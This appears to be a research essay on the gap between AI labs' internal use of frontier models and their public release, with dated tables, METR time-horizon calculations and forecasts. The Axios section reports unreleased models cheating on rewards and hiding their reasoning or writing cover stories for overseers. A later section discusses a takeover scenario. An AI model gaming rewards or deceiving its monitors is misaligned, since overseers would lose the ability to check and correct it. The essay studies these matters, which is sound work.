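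A lead of several months is plausible. Earlier in October, Anthropic had said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, about eight months after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview. That comparison covers only one skill, and OpenAI may have been much closer to Anthropic. Amodei was also defending himself against Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company's response to a backlash over its leaked AI safety bill. Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer, and a larger lead would make that sacrifice more impressive.

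### Google DeepMind and praise before a launch

Google DeepMind's leaders do not seem to have said publicly how large their internal lead is. The closest they have come is a claim about the pace of releases. In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now heads the lab, credited AI that helps design, train and debug its successors with speeding up Gemini's releases. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also cites Google's finding that about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

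An unreleased model is sometimes evidence only of a delay. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines over the summer, and three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the company had not given coding enough priority. Google therefore had an unreleased flagship model but was behind its competitors.

Companies also praise models they are about to sell. These claims are easier to check because customers soon find out whether they were true. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* describes a memo to staff in March 2026. Nolan (2026) obtained a statement from Anthropic later that month, after a leak revealed Mythos. The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* covers a remark by Kavukcuoglu, and *GPT 6*, a compilation of statements about OpenAI's models, quotes the company on Astra.

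| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Claim | When customers could use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Altman | OpenAI has finished pretraining "Spud" and expects a "very strong model" in "a few weeks" | 23 April, if Spud became GPT-5.5 |
| 26 March | Anthropic spokesperson | The new model is "a step change" | Never, but the comparable Fable 5 came out on 9 June |
| June | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | The model code-named 5.6 is a big step up from GPT-5.5 | 9 July |
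| 1 August | OpenAI | An internal version of Astra, "our next major model", produced new mathematics | 4 September |
| September | Kavukcuoglu | Gemini 4 is near release | 13 October |

In every case, customers could use the model or a comparable one within 11 weeks. The claims mostly advertise the next product. They cover a biased sample of the models companies have, because a company has little reason to praise a model it never plans to sell.

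If Spud became GPT-5.5, which is speculative, its pretraining ended at least three weeks before its release. Anthropic told Nolan that "early access customers" were already trying Mythos, so outsiders first had access no more than 30 days after wide internal use began on 24 February.

### The Axios report of 24 November 2026

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, instead of relying on executives, who choose their words with customers and investors in mind. They told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. They also said that recent advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had shocked researchers, who found the models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

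Reinforcement learning causes part of the trouble, because a more capable model is also better at getting its reward by cheating. Researchers had also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for the people checking it.

People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep future ones for internal use. Companies could still give outsiders some access to those models by selling products for business, science and mathematics. Others questioned whether to train new models at all. Some thought researchers would find a way to control the models, while others were not convinced. Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their executives no longer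 understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. It had already delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. As Mills reports their replies, neither spokesperson disputed that the unreleased models are far more powerful. Their silence on this point does not quite confirm it, since a denial would also have given competitors information.

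The sources described the lead in terms of capability and gave no figure in months. Mills's public examples come from mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased "research" version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of proofs. But a research version that can produce such proofs may still be far from a product, and its lead in ordinary office work could be much smaller.

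The size of the lead also depends on which public models the sources had in mind. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If the unreleased models were far ahead of these, the companies had a large lead within days of releasing their best products. If some of the sources meant September's models, customers may already have received part of the improvement before the article appeared.

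An employee who wants development to slow down has a reason to stress how powerful the models are, and so does one who owns shares. Anthropic had gone public by then. The more than two dozen sources are very unlikely to have invented the same story, although colleagues who have seen the same demonstrations can share an exaggerated impression. The article is good evidence that both companies had much better models in November than the public did, but it doesn't establish how much better they were or how long the public would have to wait.

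### Whether a wide gap is itself dangerous

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts how AI might develop, has argued that holding models back can make a catastrophe more likely. *Beware delaying public deployment*, written around June 2026, describes a company that uses a model internally for AI research and gets a more capable successor. If the successor eventually takes over, it may do so after its public release, but its goals depend on the earlier model that helped to make it. By the time anyone tests the successor for release, it may be too late to intervene.

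A wide gap also leaves fewer people able to notice the danger. In *AI 2027*, the group's best-known scenario, only the leading company and a few officials see AI research accelerate. The public uses models that are months behind, and nobody reacts effectively. Early release would spread power more widely and give outside researchers better models to study. The post therefore recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use. It suggests releasing models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using them for that research.

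Liberty raises a related worry about competition. If a company can use each unreleased model to build the next one before rivals catch up, releasing a model doesn't close the gap. This depends on whether the company's private advantage grows faster than techniques spread to its rivals.

Internal models also raise security concerns. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out that a country wanting to reach the frontier by theft has to steal an internal model, because by the time a model is public, its developer has newer ones. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Delaney and Acharya want the government to know much more about such models and how companies protect them.

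But they also think the gap can serve as an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders repair software before attackers get the same tools. Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview, because attackers can't use flaws that partners fix before a release. The same reasoning applies to biological weapons, perhaps more strongly, because defending against a new disease takes longer than repairing software.

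Early release also helps other developers catch up, because they can use the model for their own AI research or train their models on its outputs. This speeds up the whole field and leaves less time to make it safe. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that this is plausibly the biggest drawback of its proposal, and suggests that safeguards against using a model for frontier AI research might reduce it. It also accepts that delaying release probably lowers the risk of catastrophic misuse in the short term and could be a useful step towards delaying development. But it argues that, over longer periods, society copes better with frequent small improvements than with one large jump after a long wait.

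The disagreement is mostly about which danger comes first. If the main danger is that criminals will use a model for hacking, it is sensible to hold the model back for a few weeks while defenders work, and the AI Futures Project's argument gives little reason to hurry. If the model can do AI research with little supervision, most of the danger starts with internal use, and delaying the release does nothing about it. Mythos Preview had some of both problems. The AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic should have released it soon after training because it posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe. That sets a very high bar for caution, since a wave of attacks on hospitals and banks would fall well short of a global catastrophe and still be worth waiting two months to prevent.

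Companies can also tell people about a model before letting them use it. Anthropic published a detailed account of Mythos Preview two months before it sold anything comparable, so public knowledge lagged less than public access. According to the post, limited access for partners is probably not enough, because wide use teaches people what a model can do, much as Murati argued in 2024. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026 came closer to the post's recommendation because they also slowed the company's own work with the model, though most of the freed computing power went to other models.

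## Whether the interval has shortened, held steady or grown

The time from the end of pretraining to general availability has fallen since 2020 among OpenAI's newly pretrained models with usable dates. We have too little evidence to tell whether staff now use a model for a longer or shorter time before customers get it. These comparisons exclude models that companies never released, which in 2026 included some of the best.

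### The dated models in one table

Each date in the table has a grade of C (confident), L (likely) or S (speculative). "Restricted release" gives the earliest known date of outside access. The second column separates newly pretrained models from updates. Companies rarely say which kind a release is, so some of these labels are inferences.

Model 2's training date comes from 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report about a METR assessment of Anthropic. METR listed four unreleased Anthropic models and said Model 2 finished training in July 2026. This is presumably the same Model 2 that Anthropic disclosed in August.

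| Model | Base | End of training | Wide internal use | Restricted release | General availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | New | Pretraining: before 14 Feb 2019 (C) | Unknown | May 2019 (C) | 5 Nov 2019 (C) |
| GPT-3 | New | Pretraining: Jan to late May 2020 (L) | By June 2020 (C) | June 2020 (L) | 18 Nov 2021 (C) |
| Gopher | New | Pretraining: 9 to 31 Dec 2020 (C) | Unknown | None | Never |
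| First Claude | New | Spring 2022, stage unclear (L) | Unknown | About Jan 2023 (S) | 14 Mar 2023 (L) |
| GPT-4 | New | Pretraining: Aug 2022 (L) | Unknown | By 7 Feb 2023 (C) | 14 Mar 2023 (C) |
| Llama 2 | New | Post-training: 1 to 18 July 2023 (C) | Unknown | Unknown | 18 July 2023 (C) |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | New | After 10 May 2023, stage unclear (L) | Unknown | Dec 2023 (L) | 8 Feb 2024 (L) |
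| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | Probably new | 29 Jan to 29 Apr 2024, stage unclear (L) | Unknown | Unknown | 20 June 2024 (L) |
| GPT-4.5 | New | Probably pretraining: Sept 2024 (L) | Unknown | Unknown | 27 Feb 2025 (L) |
| Grok 3 | New | Pretraining: early Jan 2025 (L) | Unknown | Unknown | 19 Feb 2025 (L) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Unclear | Last stage: Mar to 22 May 2025 (C) | By 15 May 2025 (L) | Undated | 22 May 2025 (L) |
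| GPT-5 | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown | By 10 July 2025 (C) | 7 Aug 2025 (C) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Update | Unknown | By mid-Jan 2026 (S) | By 24 Jan 2026 (C) | 5 Feb 2026 (L) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | New | Unknown | 24 Feb 2026 (C) | 7 Apr 2026 (C) | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | Probably new | Pretraining: by Mar 2026 (S) | Undated | By early Apr 2026 (L) | 23 Apr 2026 (L) |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown | By 26 May 2026 (S) | 9 June 2026 (C) |
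| GPT-5.6 | Unclear | Final snapshot: by 26 June 2026 (C) | Unknown | By 26 June 2026 (C) | 9 July 2026 (C) |
| Model 2 | Unclear | July 2026, stage unclear (L) | By 15 July 2026 (C) | None known | No known release |
| GPT-6 Astra | New | Pretraining: 30 Apr to 20 July 2026 (L) | 20 July to 20 Aug 2026 (S) | 3 Sept 2026 (C) | 4 Sept 2026 (L) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | New | Pretraining: after 21 July 2026 (S) | 21 July to mid-Sept 2026 (S) | 30 Sept 2026 (C) | 13 Oct 2026 (C) |

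The internal-use column has the fewest entries, and only Mythos Preview has an exact start date there. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also marks the start of internal access only for Mythos Preview, though it shows the releases of the company's main models since Claude 1.

### From pretraining to general availability

OpenAI's models form the best series because each interval runs between the same two steps at the same company. The public waited 18 to 23 months for GPT-3, 195 to 225 days for GPT-4, 150 to 179 days for GPT-4.5 and 46 to 127 days for GPT-6 Astra. These ranges don't overlap, so each wait was shorter than the one before, although the exact lengths are uncertain.

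Each of the four waits is shorter than the one before, which would happen by chance one time in 24. That is moderately good evidence of a decline, but the series has gaps. GPT-5 has no date for the end of pretraining, and GPT-5.5's wait is known only to be at least about three weeks. GPT-3 is also an awkward starting point, since thousands of developers were using it during most of its wait. Without GPT-3, the remaining three waits would be in falling order by chance one time in six.

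Astra strengthens the case that the interval has shortened. Despite the training pause and delayed release, it reached the public sooner after pretraining than GPT-4.5 did. The other companies' figures also suggest a decline but are harder to use. The wait for Claude fell from about a year for the first model to between two and five months for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, if Anthropic meant the same stage of training both times. Google's figures are only upper limits, and xAI has only one usable figure.

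Recent waits also look short because the slower models haven't been released yet. If a company finished pretraining a model on 1 September 2026 and released it by 5 December, the wait was at most 95 days. A model that will take seven months isn't in the data yet. Any average for the latest models therefore includes only the quick releases, and it will rise as the slower ones come out.

Updates need to be compared separately from new models. Only minimum waits are available for them: 11 days for Claude Opus 4.5, 12 for Opus 4.6 and 13 for GPT-5.6, which may not be an update. These don't show a trend, but averaging updates and new models together can create a false one. Suppose new models always take four months and updates always take one. A company that releases one of each has an average wait of 2.5 months. If it then releases five updates for every new model, the average falls to (4 + 5)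 ÷ 6 = 1.5 months, though no model arrives sooner. Companies now release many more updates than in 2023, so an average over all releases would have fallen even if the waits for updates and new models had stayed the same.

### Internal use and restricted release

OpenAI's staff used GPT-3 for at least 17 months before the public could. The next model with any useful evidence is Claude Opus 4, five years later, and the only firm figure for it is a minimum of one week. Those two intervals don't establish a trend. The estimates for 2026 are speculative: 15 to 46 days for Astra and about 28 to 84 days for Gemini 4 Argon.

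More dates are available for the interval between restricted release and general availability. It was about six months for GPT-2, 17 months for GPT-3, at least five weeks for GPT-4, four weeks for GPT-5 and 13 days for Argon. By OpenAI's announced dates, it was one day for Astra, although some testers had it earlier. This interval has clearly shortened since 2021 for models that reached the public.

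Since 2025, though, it has partly grown back. Google returned to a restricted release with Argon, and Mythos Preview never got beyond one.

### What unreleased models do to an average

The table includes usable evidence about internal use in the second half of 2026, or shortly before it, for four models: Astra, Argon, Mythos Preview and Model 2. Averaging only completed intervals would exclude Mythos Preview and Model 2, and would give an average between 22 and 65 days for the other two.

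By 5 December, 284 days had passed since Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, and at least 143 since they began using Model 2. Counting those days as if both models had come out on 5 December gives the lowest possible average for all four:

(15 + 28 + 284 + 143) ÷ 4 ≈ 118 days

So the true average is at least 118 days, while leaving out the two unreleased models gives an average of at most 65 days. The true average may not be finite, because Anthropic doesn't plan to release either model.

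A better summary is the share of models released within a given time of wide internal use. Two of the four reached the public within 12 weeks, and the other two still hadn't after 20. The usual methods for estimating such shares from censored data assume that an unreleased model has the same prospects of release as a released one had at the same age. That is false for Model 2, which Anthropic built with no intention of selling. It is more honest to report the number of such models separately and leave them out of any estimate of how long a release takes.

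A sensible rule is to count an unreleased model only if staff used it widely for real work, as they did with Mythos Preview and Model 2. Counting every exploratory model would make the wait look very long without showing that the public was missing anything.

Two other models on METR's list might belong. One, called "Unreleased 2022", finished training almost four years ago. The other, Model 4, which METR labelled unreleased, finished in September or October 2026, according to 新智元. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR published its assessment. If Fable 5.2 is Model 4, which is speculative, it reached the public between 9 and 69 days after its training ended.

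### How much capability a wait is worth

Expressing a release delay as a difference in capability requires a measure of how fast models improve. METR uses the length of the tasks a model can do. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to each model's results. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. Task length here means the time a person takes, which may be several times longer than the model takes.

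If this horizon doubles every D days, a wait of L days is worth a factor of

2^(L/D)

METR long estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or about 212 days. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave a similar historical figure of 210 days, but 185 for 2024 and 135 for 2025. METR then revised its task suite. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth after that revision at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold a year before 2024. Tenfold annual growth means a doubling time of 365 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 110 days.

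| Wait | L | D | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, pretraining to general availability | 195 to 225 days | 212 days | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, pretraining to general availability | 46 to 127 days | 110 days | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Mythos Preview, internal use to restricted release | 42 days | 110 days | 1.3 |
| Mythos Preview's internal use to Fable 5's release | 105 days | 110 days | 1.9 |

GPT-4 and Astra can be compared directly. The public waited much less time for Astra, but AI may have progressed as much during that wait as during GPT-4's. At the faster pace, 114 days bring as much progress as 220 did before, so a company that halves the wait before release while progress doubles in speed keeps the same lead.

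The two Mythos figures count from internal use rather than the end of pretraining, so they are too low to compare directly with GPT-4's. If pretraining ended a month before staff got the model, customers who wanted this level of ability waited 135 days for Fable 5. Progress over that time was a factor of 2.3, slightly more than during the wait for GPT-4.

#### Whether the doubling times can bear this use

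*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in the human task times to METR's calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, which would change the factor of 1.9 by about 0.1. The horizons were much less certain, but an error that inflates every model's horizon by the same proportion doesn't affect the ratio between two of them. A bias that grows with task length would change the ratio. Such a bias could arise if METR hired stronger people for its harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

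Equal multiplications of the time horizon may also represent unequal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data for 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. METR put GPT-4's horizon at about four minutes, which is in that range. A doubling there probably represented less progress than a doubling for Mythos Preview, so the table is likely to understate how much progress the later wait represented.

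However, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with task lengths that OpenAI and Google reported from their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant exaggeration wouldn't affect the factors, but Naam also found that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation did. If so, customers doing everyday research work lost less from the recent waits than the table suggests.

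METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, a warning it added when it tested an early Mythos Preview. Its November update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The 110-day figure is therefore an extrapolation from weaker models. It is good enough to show that a shorter wait need not mean a smaller lead, but not to show whether Astra's lead was larger or smaller than GPT-4's.

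### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on the recent pace. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR did not measure how long each model took to build or release. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was "developing" its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which a reader could take to mean that those times had halved.

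The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to such tests than its rivals' are.

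METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR got from the index to its conclusion. METR also lacked unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

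*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that data from public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased internal models rule out that reading, and adding them to the earlier data raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. Leaving out unreleased models can therefore hide a change in the speed of progress as well as shorten the average wait.

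dprkay was less sure. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted the scores quite well, and with such wide error bars the whole pattern might be noise.

#### The lead in November

The index also allows a rough estimate of Anthropic's internal lead. Model 4 scored 178.6, against 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, the best public model in 新智元's comparison. dprkay reads the recent trend as 29 points a year, which makes the gap of 4.1 points worth about seven weeks of progress:

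4.1 ÷ 29 × 365 ≈ 52 days

At the pace before October 2025, the same gap would have taken about 14 weeks to close. A company's lead, measured in months, can therefore halve either because the models got closer together or because progress got faster. For Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, dprkay found gaps of only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks, to public models of the same date.

If task horizon growth sped up as much as the index did, horizons grew more over the 105 days to Fable 5 than the earlier table suggests. Doubling the pace cuts the doubling time, D, from 110 days to 55 and raises the growth factor from 1.9 to 3.8. METR's range for the speedup, 1.3 to 3 times, gives factors from 2.4 to 7.3. This is speculative, because the index and the horizons may not move together, and the 110 days may already include some of the acceleration.

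That day METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of that judgement 113 days after 15 July. Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and several other models had come out in the meantime, so a release date would have been a poor guide to when outsiders could learn about this risk.

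### Outside estimates and forecasts

One commentator's rule of thumb is two to six weeks for updates and one to three months for new pretrained models. If the range for new models is counted from the end of pretraining, it fits Grok 3 and is compatible with Astra and Argon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 took far longer. The range for updates is plausible but untested, because the known figures of 11 to 13 days are minimums and the actual waits could have been much longer. The rule is a reasonable guess for models that a company intends to sell soon, but it doesn't help estimate the interval for Mythos Preview or Model 2.

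In his post with Anders, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research instead compared a job at a frontier company, with its private information, to an imaginary crystal ball that showed him what he would otherwise know *n* months later. He thought the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if *n* were about 2.5, and company staff he asked gave a similar median.

His estimate does not measure release lag, because much of the information he had in mind concerns how companies train models to be safe and how their leaders react to bad news, which a release might never reveal. The estimate also leaves out the benefit of using the newest models for research. He is unusually well connected, so an ordinary reader is presumably further behind than he is. He thought staff had little advantage on new models specifically, because companies by then usually released a model soon after finishing its training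 and tests.

Shlegeris expected insiders' advantage to shrink at first, since OpenAI could probably no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. But if AI research by AI put one company well ahead, that company would have less reason to release anything. Rumours might also stop, and a two-month delay could then make much of an outsider's work irrelevant. Products that hide the underlying model, such as research and coding agents, would add to outsiders' disadvantage even if companies released them quickly. Regulation or pressure from employees could counter these effects.

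Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gave similar reasons why companies might keep research-capable models internal. Half of the 20 who clearly answered expected companies to do so. The wish to preserve a competitive advantage came up in 12 of 25 transcripts, and limited computing power in 10. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case selling that computing to customers would be a waste.

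Financial pressure to release models came up in 10 transcripts. A startup founder argued that companies have to keep raising billions from investors and need growing revenue to show them. Six of the 20 gave mixed answers. These counts are better evidence of which arguments researchers found persuasive in August and September 2025 than of what companies will do. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviewers had recruited some participants because of their writing on self-improving AI.

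The events of 2026 partly fit the second half of Shlegeris's forecast. METR estimated that AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's research substantially, and Anthropic kept to itself a model that its staff used heavily. But no company had a clear lead over its rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new top models between September and November, and that competition still gave them a strong reason to sell their models.

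The wait before public release may start to grow. Responding to METR's findings, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that companies would probably have AI able to replace all their human researchers in 2027, unless they deliberately slowed down. A company with such a system could gain more from using it than from selling it, and by Shlegeris's argument the wait would start to grow at that point.
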